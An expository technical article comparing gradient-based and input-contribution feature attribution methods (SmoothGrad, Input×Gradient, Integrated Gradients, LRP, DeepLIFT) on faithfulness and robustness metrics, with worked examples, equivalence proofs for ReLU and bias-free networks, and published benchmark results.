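# Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient and LRP compared with pure gradients on faithfulness and robustness

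## What the methods compute and what the tests measure

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. A neural network takes a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, the coordinates that encode each word of a sentence, or the values in a row of a table) and computes one or more scores, such as one for "cat" and one for "dog". A feature attribution method gives each input feature a number for how much it matters to one of those scores. For images, researchers usually draw these numbers as a heatmap over the picture.

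Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. Krishna and colleagues studied six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). The methods disagree partly because they compute different quantities. Pure gradient methods score a feature by how fast the output would change if the feature changed a little. Input-contribution methods multiply a rate of this kind by the feature's value, or by its distance from a reference value, to estimate how much of the output the feature supplied. Researchers compare the two groups mainly on faithfulness and robustness. Faithfulness is how well the attributions match the changes in the model's output when inputs change. Robustness is how little the attributions change when the input changes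 slightly.

### Scores, gradients and regions

A network computes its scores in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers xᵢ from the layer below by learned weights wᵢⱼ, sums the products and adds a constant bⱼ, called the bias: zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ. The unit then applies a nonlinear function to zⱼ, commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. We write f(x) for the score being explained, usually a logit, at the input x. Its gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one per input feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes as that feature alone increases.

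A classifier picks the class with the highest score, class(x) = argmax_c f_c(x) (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017, *SmoothGrad*). The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, so a small step there can change the label. ReLUs also divide the input space into activation regions. Each ReLU is either on (it outputs the value it receives) or off (it outputs 0), and all inputs in a region share the same on/off pattern. If a network has no other nonlinearities, it is a linear function plus a constant inside each region, so its gradient there is constant. At the border between two regions the score is continuous, but the gradient can jump. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10, f(x) = ReLU(x − 10). Its gradient is 0 below x = 10 and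 1 above it, while its output rises continuously from zero.

Adversarial training changes how the model is trained, not how its explanations are computed. An adversarial perturbation is a very small change to an input that disrupts the model's output. Ordinary training minimises the average loss L(x) over the training examples. Adversarial training takes the largest loss L(x + δ) for each example, over all changes δ up to some small size, and minimises the average of these losses, so the network learns to give the right label even under the worst such change.

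### Rates of change: the plain gradient and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient method uses the derivative itself as the attribution:

φᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The pure gradient measures how fast the score would change if a feature rose by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early source for its use on images, in saliency maps that highlight the areas of a picture relevant to a class. Many saliency maps show the absolute value of the gradient and drop its sign. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest this is because the useful sign depends on context. For example, the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background. In the MNIST dataset, the handwritten digits are always white, so a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the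 class.

Raw gradient maps look noisy, and it is not obvious whether the noise belongs to the network's real behaviour or to the method. Smilkov and colleagues examined the derivative for a single pixel while they moved an image along a very short line in a random direction (noise with a standard deviation of 0.01). A person could not tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image along the line correctly, yet the derivatives swung strongly. They therefore proposed to average the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

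SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f(x + ηₖ)/∂xᵢ, with each ηₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

SmoothGrad still computes a rate of change, but averages it over a neighbourhood of the input. On the Inception v3 image classifier, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. These were judgements by eye, because there was no ground truth to measure against. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average is exactly the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at x is the mean of f over the same noise. This holds only for signed gradients. Some versions of SmoothGrad take absolute values before averaging, and the result is then no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

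### From rates to contributions

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use two investments to explain the step from rates to contributions. A linear model predicts total capital after ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar in the second investment returns almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. If the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000. The first investment contributes 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and the second contributes 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. (The paper mistakenly prints $1,000 for the second contribution, which doesn't match its own total.) The first investment therefore ranks first by contribution, even though the second has the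 larger gradient.

Both rankings are correct. The gradient helps someone decide where to put the next dollar, while the contributions show where the present capital came from. Ancona and colleagues call gradient attributions local and contribution attributions global. Both kinds explain a single input, so even a global attribution doesn't describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) adopts the same division and argues that researchers should compare local and global attributions separately because they capture different aspects of the model.

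In a linear model, multiplying a feature's slope by its value gives the feature's contribution to the output. A deep network has different slopes in different places, and the input-contribution methods differ mainly in which slopes they use.

Input×Gradient takes the slope at the input itself:

φᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Input×Gradient estimates how much the score would fall if a feature went to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant. Zero is therefore an implicit reference point. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a feature with the value 0 always receives an attribution of 0. If black pixels have the value 0 and a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will never highlight the ball. They also warn against reading too much into how sharp the maps look, because multiplying by the image can copy the image's own edges into the map.

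The assumption of a constant slope fails when the score saturates, that is, when it rises and then flattens. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the plain gradient and Input×Gradient both give the only feature in the model a score of 0, although moving that feature from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy is Integrated Gradients (IG), which replaces the slope at the input by the average slope on the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

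IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average slope is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the score. IG gives each feature its share of the change in score when all the features move together from the baseline to the input. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and LRP researchers call it conservation. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral, with one gradient computation per point.

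The baseline stands for "feature absent", and the user has to choose it. The usual choice is a black image for photographs and a vector of zeros for word embeddings. Shrikumar and colleagues used zeros for MNIST, where zero is the background colour. For DNA sequences, they used the expected frequencies of the four letters or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence. The choice can matter a great deal. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which the sign of the attribution differed for most features between IG with a zero baseline and IG with a mean baseline.

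Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works backwards through the network instead of along a line in input space. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents it as an extension of the linear case, where the term wᵢxᵢ is plainly the contribution of feature i. The procedure starts with the logit as the "relevance" of the output unit and splits that amount among the units of the layer below, then splits each of their shares in turn, until it reaches the input. Under the epsilon rule, a lower unit i receives

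Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼxᵢ and zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

LRP's epsilon rule passes each unit's relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed to the unit's sum, zⱼ. The small constant ε keeps the fraction from exploding when zⱼ is near zero. Take a unit with relevance 8, no bias, and two inputs that contribute 3 and 1. With ε close to zero, the inputs receive 6 and 2. With ε = 1, they receive 4.8 and 1.6, and ε absorbs the remaining 1.6. A bias also absorbs a share, so the total relevance at the input equals the logit only when the biases and ε absorb nothing. Another variant, the gamma rule, gives positive contributions extra weight. Practitioners often combine rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 for the fully connected classification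 layer and a different rule for the convolutional layers.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, combines the backward pass with an explicit baseline. The user runs the baseline through the network once and records the activation of every unit. The Rescale rule then assigns each nonlinearity g a multiplier, the ratio of its change in output to its change in input:

m = (g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′)

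Here z′ is the unit's value under the baseline. When z and z′ are nearly equal, the ordinary derivative replaces m. The overall multiplier mᵢ for a feature is the product of the weights and multipliers along each path from the feature to the output, summed over all paths. The attribution is φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·mᵢ. DeepLIFT measures something close to what IG measures, but it averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately, in one backward pass, while IG averages the slope of the whole network along the line from x′ to x.

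The table applies all six methods to the two one-feature functions above, with a baseline of 0 and a negligible ε.

| Method | Question about the model | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How fast does the score move under a tiny change? | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | How fast does it move on average nearby? | near 0 for small σ | between 0.5 and 1, depending on σ |
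| Input×Gradient | How much would the score fall at zero, if the present slope held? | 0 | 10.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | How much of the change from the baseline came from this feature? | 1 | 0.1 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | What share of the score reaches this feature, layer by layer? | 0 | 10.1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | What share of the change from the baseline reaches it, unit by unit? | 1 | 0.1 |
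| *Actual change from the baseline* | | *1* | *0.1* |

In the last column, Input×Gradient and LRP assign 10.1 to the feature, leaving −10 for the bias. These values sum to 0.1, the change in the output, but the feature's share is far larger than that change. The two methods give the same result here, as they do in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

When features interact, even a complete attribution may not predict the effect of removing one feature. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with two inputs, in effect f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The score is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input is set to 0 but falls to 0 if both are. IG and DeepLIFT give each input ½, which divides the total fairly but doesn't match the effect of removing one input alone. The number of features a test removes at once therefore affects its result.

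### Measures of faithfulness

The tests of faithfulness compare an attribution with changes in the model's output. *RISE* (2018) introduced the deletion and insertion curves. For deletion, one sorts the features from the highest attribution to the lowest and replaces them with a neutral value one after another (or in small batches), recording the probability p of the class each time. With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input after k of its d features have gone, the score is approximately the area under the resulting curve:

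Deletion = (1/d) Σₖ p(x⁽ᵏ⁾)

A small area means that the probability dropped sharply early on, so the model needed the top-ranked features. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in the same order. If y⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k additions, the score is (1/d) Σₖ p(y⁽ᵏ⁾). Here a large area is better, because it means that a few top features were enough to restore the prediction. Both tests use only an attribution's ranking of the features, so two attributions with very different values but the same ranking get the same score. The scores also depend on the replacement value. Sundararajan and colleagues object that in removal tests of this kind, the prediction score may drop only because the network never saw images with features removed in training.

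Faithfulness correlation uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines it for subsets A of a fixed size. In the notation of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), slightly simplified, it is

Corr over random A of ( f(x) − f(x with A at the baseline), Σ_{i in A} φᵢ )

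One test repeatedly resets a few randomly chosen features to the baseline and measures how well the drop in the score correlates with the sum of their attributions. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the result is an estimate from a sample. Ancona and colleagues ran a similar test with a zero baseline, drawing one hundred subsets per input and varying their size from a single feature to about 80 per cent of all features. In the investment example, with single-feature subsets and a zero baseline, the correlation is +1 for the contributions and −1 for the raw gradient. The gradient is still correct there, because it describes the effect of small changes to the features, while the test measures the effect of removing them.

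Yeh and colleagues proposed Infidelity, which allows any kind of perturbation. If I is a random vector of changes that one subtracts from the input, then

Infidelity = E over I of [ ( Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the change in output that the attribution predicts when the input is perturbed and the change that occurs. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The perturbation can be a small step in one feature, a random subset of features reset to a baseline, a baseline with noise added, or a square patch cut out of an image, and the choice affects which methods do well.

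The formula multiplies φᵢ by the size of the change, which is correct when φᵢ is a rate. In the investment example, withdrawing $1,000 from the first investment gives a predicted loss of 1.05 × 1,000 = $1,050, which equals the real loss. A contribution already includes the input, so multiplying it by dollars would give a meaningless number. Yeh and colleagues therefore restrict the perturbation for input-contribution methods to moving chosen features to the baseline, and the predicted change becomes the sum of those features' attributions. The contributions in the investment example then also have an Infidelity of 0.

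### Measures of stability

Max-Sensitivity, also from Yeh and colleagues, is the largest change in the attribution within a ball of radius r around the input:

Max-Sensitivity = max over y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖

Its plain reading is a worst case: how different could the explanation have been for an input almost identical to this one? The local Lipschitz constant divides the change in the attribution by the distance that produced it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, estimate it as

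L(x) = max over y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖

The local Lipschitz ratio is the steepest rate at which the explanation changes near x. Lower values mean more stability on both this measure and Max-Sensitivity, but the two can behave differently near the border of an activation region. For f(x) = ReLU(x − 10) and a radius of 0.2, the plain gradient falls from 1 to 0 when the input drops below 10, so Max-Sensitivity is 1 at both x = 10.1 and x = 10.001. The Lipschitz ratio rises from about 10 at the first point to about 1,000 at the second, and it grows without limit as x approaches the border. Yeh and colleagues prefer Max-Sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the attributions do.

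Units complicate comparisons on either measure. A gradient is measured in score per unit of input and a contribution in score, so the raw values for the two groups are on different scales. Multiplying an attribution by ten also multiplies its Max-Sensitivity by ten without changing the heatmap. Stability alone also doesn't make an attribution good, since a method that returned the same map for every image would have a perfect Max-Sensitivity of 0, but the user would learn nothing about the model from it.

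The robustness of an attribution differs from the robustness of a prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took a photograph of a bull mastiff and searched for a nearby image that would change the saliency map as much as possible. The two images looked almost identical, and the network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, but the saliency maps were remarkably different. Conversely, a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient attribution is perfectly stable, but a tiny change to an input very close to the decision boundary can change its label.

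How stable an attribution should be depends partly on the model and the user's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a classifier that relies on both the object in the picture and background noise, where the noise matters for only some images. An engineer debugging this classifier would want the explanation to include the noisy pixels, even if the maps then differ between near-identical images. A scientist studying the phenomenon behind the data would want those pixels left out, and for that use Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the attribution may need to be more stable than the model it explains.

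## Proofs of when the input-multiplied methods agree

Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT started from different ideas, but their results overlap more than you would expect from their formulas. Ancona and colleagues proved four propositions about when such methods give the same results, and later authors extended them to networks without biases. These proofs matter for any comparison with pure gradients because, if two methods must give the same numbers on a network, testing both on it adds no information beyond testing one.

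### One formula for several methods

By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to a feature is a sum over all paths through the network from that feature to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes g′(z) of the nonlinearities along it. Ancona and colleagues keep this sum but replace each slope with another number, m. This gives a modified derivative, Dᵢ, and the choice of m determines the method.

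| Method | Attribution | Multiplier m at each nonlinearity g |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | xᵢ · Dᵢ | g′(z) |
| LRP, epsilon rule | xᵢ · Dᵢ | g(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Dᵢ | (g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′) |

Proposition 1 proves the formula for LRP, and Proposition 2 proves the one for DeepLIFT. The DeepLIFT result follows almost directly from the method's definition, which already chains multipliers along paths. LRP distributes shares of relevance and never computes a derivative, so its proof takes more steps. IG isn't in the table because it averages the gradient of the whole network without changing the individual slopes.

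The proof for LRP works backwards from the output by induction, with ε small enough to ignore. Let aⱼ = g(zⱼ) be the output of unit j, and Dⱼ the modified derivative of the score with respect to aⱼ. The claim is that the relevance of every unit is Rⱼ = aⱼ·Dⱼ. This holds at the output unit, where the relevance is the score itself and the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it holds for one layer. The epsilon rule then gives a unit i in the layer below

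Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼaᵢ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼaᵢ / zⱼ) · aⱼDⱼ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (aⱼ / zⱼ) · Dⱼ

The ratio aⱼ/zⱼ is g(zⱼ)/zⱼ, which is LRP's multiplier. The last sum is therefore the modified chain rule and equals Dᵢ. By the same argument, the claim holds at each lower layer down to the input, where aᵢ is the feature's value xᵢ.

The result also lets programmers compute epsilon-LRP or DeepLIFT in a standard deep-learning library. They override the gradient of the activation function, then multiply the resulting input gradient by the input for epsilon-LRP, or by the input's difference from the baseline for DeepLIFT.

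### ReLU networks

For a ReLU, LRP's multiplier equals the ordinary slope. When z is positive, g(z)/z = z/z = 1, and when z is negative, g(z)/z = 0/z = 0. Epsilon-LRP therefore equals Input×Gradient in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, which is the first half of Proposition 3. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) had already shown this in *Not Just A Black Box* by following relevance through two consecutive layers. Each layer divides by the activation of the unit above, which cancels the layer above's multiplication by that activation. The only denominator left is the output score, which cancels against the initial relevance. This leaves the input times a product of weights, and that product is the gradient.

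The equality holds only if biases take their share of the relevance and ε is zero. With a positive ε, the multiplier of an active ReLU becomes z/(z + ε) instead of 1. If ε = 1, a unit with z = 9 passes on 90 per cent of its signal, while a unit with z = 0.1 passes on about 9 per cent.

Researchers disagree about whether this damping helps. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) treats it as undesirable because the value of ε is fairly arbitrary and has the most effect where the denominator is small. It recommends computing the ε = 0 version as Input×Gradient, which has no denominator to stabilise. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which uses LRP maps during training, favours damping because the ε = 0 maps are noisy for deep networks and optimising the damped maps worked better in practice.

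Any difference a benchmark finds between epsilon-LRP and Input×Gradient on a pure ReLU network therefore comes from ε, the treatment of biases or the implementation. LRP with the gamma rule or a mixture of rules is a different method, and Proposition 3 doesn't cover it.

### Networks without biases

IG usually differs from Input×Gradient even in ReLU networks, because the gradient changes along the line from the baseline to the input. Without biases, it doesn't change. Take a ReLU network with every bias set to 0, and multiply its input by a positive number a. The sums in the first layer grow by the factor a. Since ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z), the outputs of that layer grow by the same factor, and so do those of every later layer. The score therefore satisfies

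f(ax) = a · f(x) for every a > 0

Multiplying z by a positive number never changes its sign, so no ReLU switches on or off along the way. The ray from the origin through x stays in one activation region, and the gradient is constant along it. The algebra gives the same answer: differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives a·∂ᵢf(ax) = a·∂ᵢf(x). IG with a zero baseline averages the gradient along exactly this ray, so

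IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂f(αx)/∂xᵢ dα = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves more generally that if f(ax) = aᵏ·f(x) for some k ≥ 1, IG with a zero baseline equals Input×Gradient divided by k. Leaky ReLUs, average pooling, max pooling and skip connections all preserve the k = 1 property, so it holds for bias-free versions of many convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG and some ResNets. The property holds for the logits, but not for the softmax probabilities.

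The second half of Proposition 3 covers when DeepLIFT matches LRP. If a network has no biases and its nonlinearities satisfy g(0) = 0, an all-zero baseline produces zero at every unit, so DeepLIFT's multiplier (g(z) − g(z′))/(z − z′) reduces to LRP's, g(z)/z. In a bias-free ReLU network with a zero baseline, Input×Gradient, epsilon-LRP with negligible ε, DeepLIFT and IG give identical attributions.

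Hesse and colleagues wanted attributions that take little enough compute to run at every training step, so they tested whether networks need biases. They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy below is the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes. The gap is the mean relative difference between Input×Gradient and a numerical estimate of IG.

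| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Gap with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases reduced accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points and nearly eliminated the difference between Input×Gradient and IG attributions. The remaining difference is error in the numerical estimate of IG's integral. With biases, the two methods gave very different attributions, so Input×Gradient is not a low-compute substitute for IG on an ordinary network.

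Hesse and colleagues also blurred AlexNet's input features, starting with the least important, and measured how high the target logit stayed. On the bias-free network, IG with 128 gradient computations and Input×Gradient with one both scored 7.38 (higher is better). The plain gradient scored 3.87, about the same as random attributions at 3.81. The ranking varied across their four metrics, and on one the plain gradient did slightly better than IG and Input×Gradient (11.25 against 11.68, where lower is better).

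A bias-free network always outputs zero for an all-zero input, a restriction that may matter in some applications. However, its predicted class stays the same when an image's contrast is lowered by multiplying the image by a constant, because this scales all the logits equally. When contrast was lowered this way, the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet fell sharply, while that of the bias-free version didn't change.

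### What the biases do

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, worked out what happens when the biases stay. They treat each bias as an extra input to the network. Scaling the features and all the biases together by a then scales the output by a, and the bias-free argument gives an exact account of the score of a ReLU network:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

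The first sum is the total of Input×Gradient. The second, B(x), is the part of the score that comes from the biases. It depends on x because a bias contributes nothing when its ReLU is inactive. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports that this decomposition held numerically to about 10⁻¹⁵, the size of rounding error. The check requires dropout to be off because dropout disables a different random set of units on each pass.

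At x = 0 the first sum vanishes, so f(0) = B(0). IG from a zero baseline sums to f(x) − f(0), and therefore

total of IG = total of Input×Gradient + B(x) − B(0)

The two totals differ by the change in the bias terms between the baseline and the input. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues' saturated function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a bias of 1 at the output and another bias of 1 inside the ReLU. The ReLU is on at the baseline of 0 and off at the input of 2.

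| | Baseline, x = 0 | Input, x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value inside the ReLU, z = 1 − x | 1 | −1 |
| Output of the ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution of the output bias | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution of the inner bias | −1 | 0 |
| x · ∂f/∂x | 0 | 0 |
| Score, f(x) | 0 | 1 |

At x = 2, Input×Gradient gives 0. Epsilon-LRP starts with a relevance of 1 at the output. The ReLU contributes 0 to that unit's sum and the output bias contributes 1, so the bias absorbs everything and the feature gets 0. (Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with avoiding saturation by means of a baseline, but the epsilon rule has no baseline.)

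DeepLIFT compares the two columns. The value inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½. The weights on either side of the ReLU are both −1, so the attribution is 2 × (−1) × ½ × (−1) = 1, which is the same as IG's.

The methods differ here because the inner bias places the border between the two activation regions at x = 1, between the baseline and the input. If that bias were 0, the function would be 1 − ReLU(−x), which is flat for all positive x, and every method would correctly give the feature 0. With the bias, raising x switches the ReLU off and removes the inner bias's contribution of −1. IG and DeepLIFT attribute that change to the feature. Input×Gradient and epsilon-LRP reflect only the state at x = 2, where the whole score comes from the output bias.

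Srinivas and Fleuret argue for a third way to handle the example. They point out that IG and DeepLIFT attributions depend on the choice of baseline, and they prefer to score the biases too, giving 1 to the output bias and 0 to the inner one. This avoids choosing a baseline, but someone who wants a score for each input feature still has to decide how to distribute the bias terms among the features.

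Bias terms in real networks aren't small. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes gradient saturation in general as bias terms supplying a substantial part of the output. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using running averages from training, also acts as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these implicit biases were often much larger than the explicit ones.

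IG isn't entirely free of saturation either. Where the score is flat along the line, the features' contributions to the integral cancel in total, but each one can still be far from zero and add noise to the map. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, therefore weight each gradient on the line by how fast the score is rising there. The price is completeness. In the saturated example, their weighted version gives the feature 2, although the score rose by only 1. (They print 2 as the answer for ordinary IG as well, but the integral gives 1.)

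### Where DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients part

DeepLIFT and IG agree exactly on that one-feature function and stay close on many larger networks. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same attributions as IG within each layer. The two methods can differ across layers because DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of successive layers. The chain rule holds for slopes at a point, but the product of the layers' average slopes is generally not the average slope of the whole network.

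DeepLIFT's answer can therefore depend on how a network computes a function. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks with the same output for every input:

f₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
f₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The only difference is whether the network subtracts 1 after the first ReLU or before it. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 1. With a zero baseline, the attributions to the two features are:

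| Method | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Input×Gradient and epsilon-LRP | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that treat the two networks differently. That is true of LRP with a sharing rule that leaves the bias out of the denominator, which gives the same four numbers as DeepLIFT. But the epsilon rule with the bias included equals Input×Gradient on ReLU networks, so it treats the two networks the same, because the gradient depends only on the function a network computes.

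Multiplication inside the network causes a larger error. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network for text and other sequences, contain gates, which multiply a signal by a number computed from the input to control how much of the signal gets through. Ancona and colleagues use the function h = ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂) to show that DeepLIFT loses completeness with such multiplication. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, both factors are 2 and the output is 4. If the backward pass uses the ordinary derivative of a product, DeepLIFT credits the whole product to each factor, so each feature gets 4 and the total is 8. IG gives the features about 2.67 and 1.33, which sum to 4.

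An early version of DeepLIFT, published by Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016, included a rule for products that splits the joint effect of the two factors equally. In this example, the rule gives each feature 2, which restores completeness, though the individual attributions still differ from those of IG. The failure therefore applies to the version of DeepLIFT that Ancona and colleagues analysed, but not to every possible version. Transformers raise a similar problem, because their attention layers also multiply quantities that depend on the input.

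### Sigmoid, softplus and tanh

LRP's multiplier g(z)/z behaves well only if the nonlinearity passes through the origin. For tanh, which does, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, and it approaches the ordinary slope as z approaches 0. The ratio can also help when tanh saturates. At z = 2, the slope is only about 0.07, while the ratio is about 0.48. For f(x) = tanh(x) at x = 2, Input×Gradient therefore gives 0.14, while LRP gives 0.96, the full change in the output from x = 0.

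The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at z = 0, and softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, equals about 0.69. LRP's multiplier is the activation's output divided by z, so it becomes very large when z is close to zero. At z = 0.01, the multiplier is about 50 for the sigmoid and 70 for softplus, although the true slopes are about 0.25 and 0.5. Only the stabiliser ε limits the multiplier as z shrinks further. On MNIST networks with these activations, Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP concentrated its attributions on a few pixels and failed to produce meaningful maps. They suggest that the large multipliers are the reason.

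### Linear models and the limits of one score per feature

Proposition 4 concerns Sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies this property if, for every set of n features, their attributions sum to the drop in the score when all n are set to zero. If n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. If n = 1, it describes occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in the score. Occlusion also equals the feature's value times an average gradient, but the gradient is averaged along a line on which only that feature changes.

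In a linear model, the slopes are the same everywhere, so all these averages are equal. Input×Gradient, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT, IG and occlusion then each give feature i its weight times its value, and they satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. By Proposition 4, they all satisfy this property only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task's inputs.

Interaction between features can make it impossible to satisfy Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 together. In the two-input saturation example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 1, setting one feature to zero leaves the score unchanged, but setting both to zero lowers it from 1 to 0. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires each attribution to be 0, while Sensitivity-2 requires them to sum to 1.

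The published proof assumes, not quite correctly, that every nonlinear model contains two features that interact in this way. The function f = x₁² + x₂² is nonlinear, but its features don't interact. Occlusion and IG both give xᵢ² to feature i, and the sum of these attributions over any set of features equals the drop in output when that set is removed. Input×Gradient gives 2xᵢ², twice the correct value. IG and occlusion therefore satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n whenever a model's output is a sum of separate functions of the individual features, even if those functions are nonlinear, though deep networks rarely have that form.

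### The Sensitivity-n experiment

No method can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n on a typical network, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For each value of n, they computed their zero-baseline version of faithfulness correlation and averaged it over about 1,000 inputs per dataset.

The networks were small or are now old. The models for handwritten digits (MNIST) were a fully connected network and a small convolutional network, each trained with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus activations. The models for photographs were a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and the larger Inception V3 on ImageNet. The models for IMDB film reviews were a shallow fully connected network and an LSTM. The experiment included no transformers. It also left out pure gradients, so its results rank the input-contribution methods and occlusion only against each other. The image inputs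 ran from −1 to 1, so "removing" a pixel turned it mid-grey, even on MNIST, where the background was −1.

Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features. Its correlation is perfect at n = 1 by construction, but it fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. For larger sets, Ancona and colleagues recommend IG, DeepLIFT or LRP. They saw the same pattern on the convolutional network with sigmoid activations when they removed pixels from a digit one by one, in the order each method ranked them. Removing Occlusion's top pixels changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 removals IG's ranking had the larger effect. Occlusion is also much slower, because it needs a separate pass through the network for every feature.

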